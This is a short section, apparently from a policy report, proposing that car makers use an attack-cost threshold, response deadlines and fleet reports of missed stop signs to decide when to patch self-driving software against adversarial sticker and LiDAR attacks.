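#### A trigger for updates

A maker can also use a threshold to decide when to act. The maker monitors new research and incidents, estimates what it would cost someone to copy each attack, and must respond when the cost of a known attack falls below the threshold. This use requires no claim about undiscovered attacks, so the lack of a cost floor matters much less. The UN rules already require makers to monitor cars in service, and this check would fit naturally into that monitoring.

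The maker's response to an attack below the cost threshold should have deadlines. Suppose the threshold is €10,000 and someone publishes a sticker pattern that costs €65 to use. The maker might have a week to test the pattern on its own cars. If the pattern works, the maker could have six months to retrain the network and repeat the safety tests. Meanwhile, the cars could rely on the map for permanent stop signs and avoid junctions that are not on it. If the pattern fails, the maker records the result and leaves the software alone, so that it doesn't have to issue an update for every paper about a research network.

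Setting the line higher gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. A maker with a €10,000 line would have to respond to the $2,300 LiDAR laser if the attack worked on its cars, whereas one with a €1,000 line could ignore it until the price fell. The line should also be higher when repairs take longer. A maker that needs six months to release a new network should act on attacks that are still expensive, because the price may fall before the repair is ready.

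A trigger can't respond to an attack if the attack's inventor keeps it secret. The maker can detect some secret attacks by having each car report every mapped stop sign that its camera misses. A single report may mean only that a lorry blocked the view, but if dozens of cars miss the same sign in one day, someone should inspect it.
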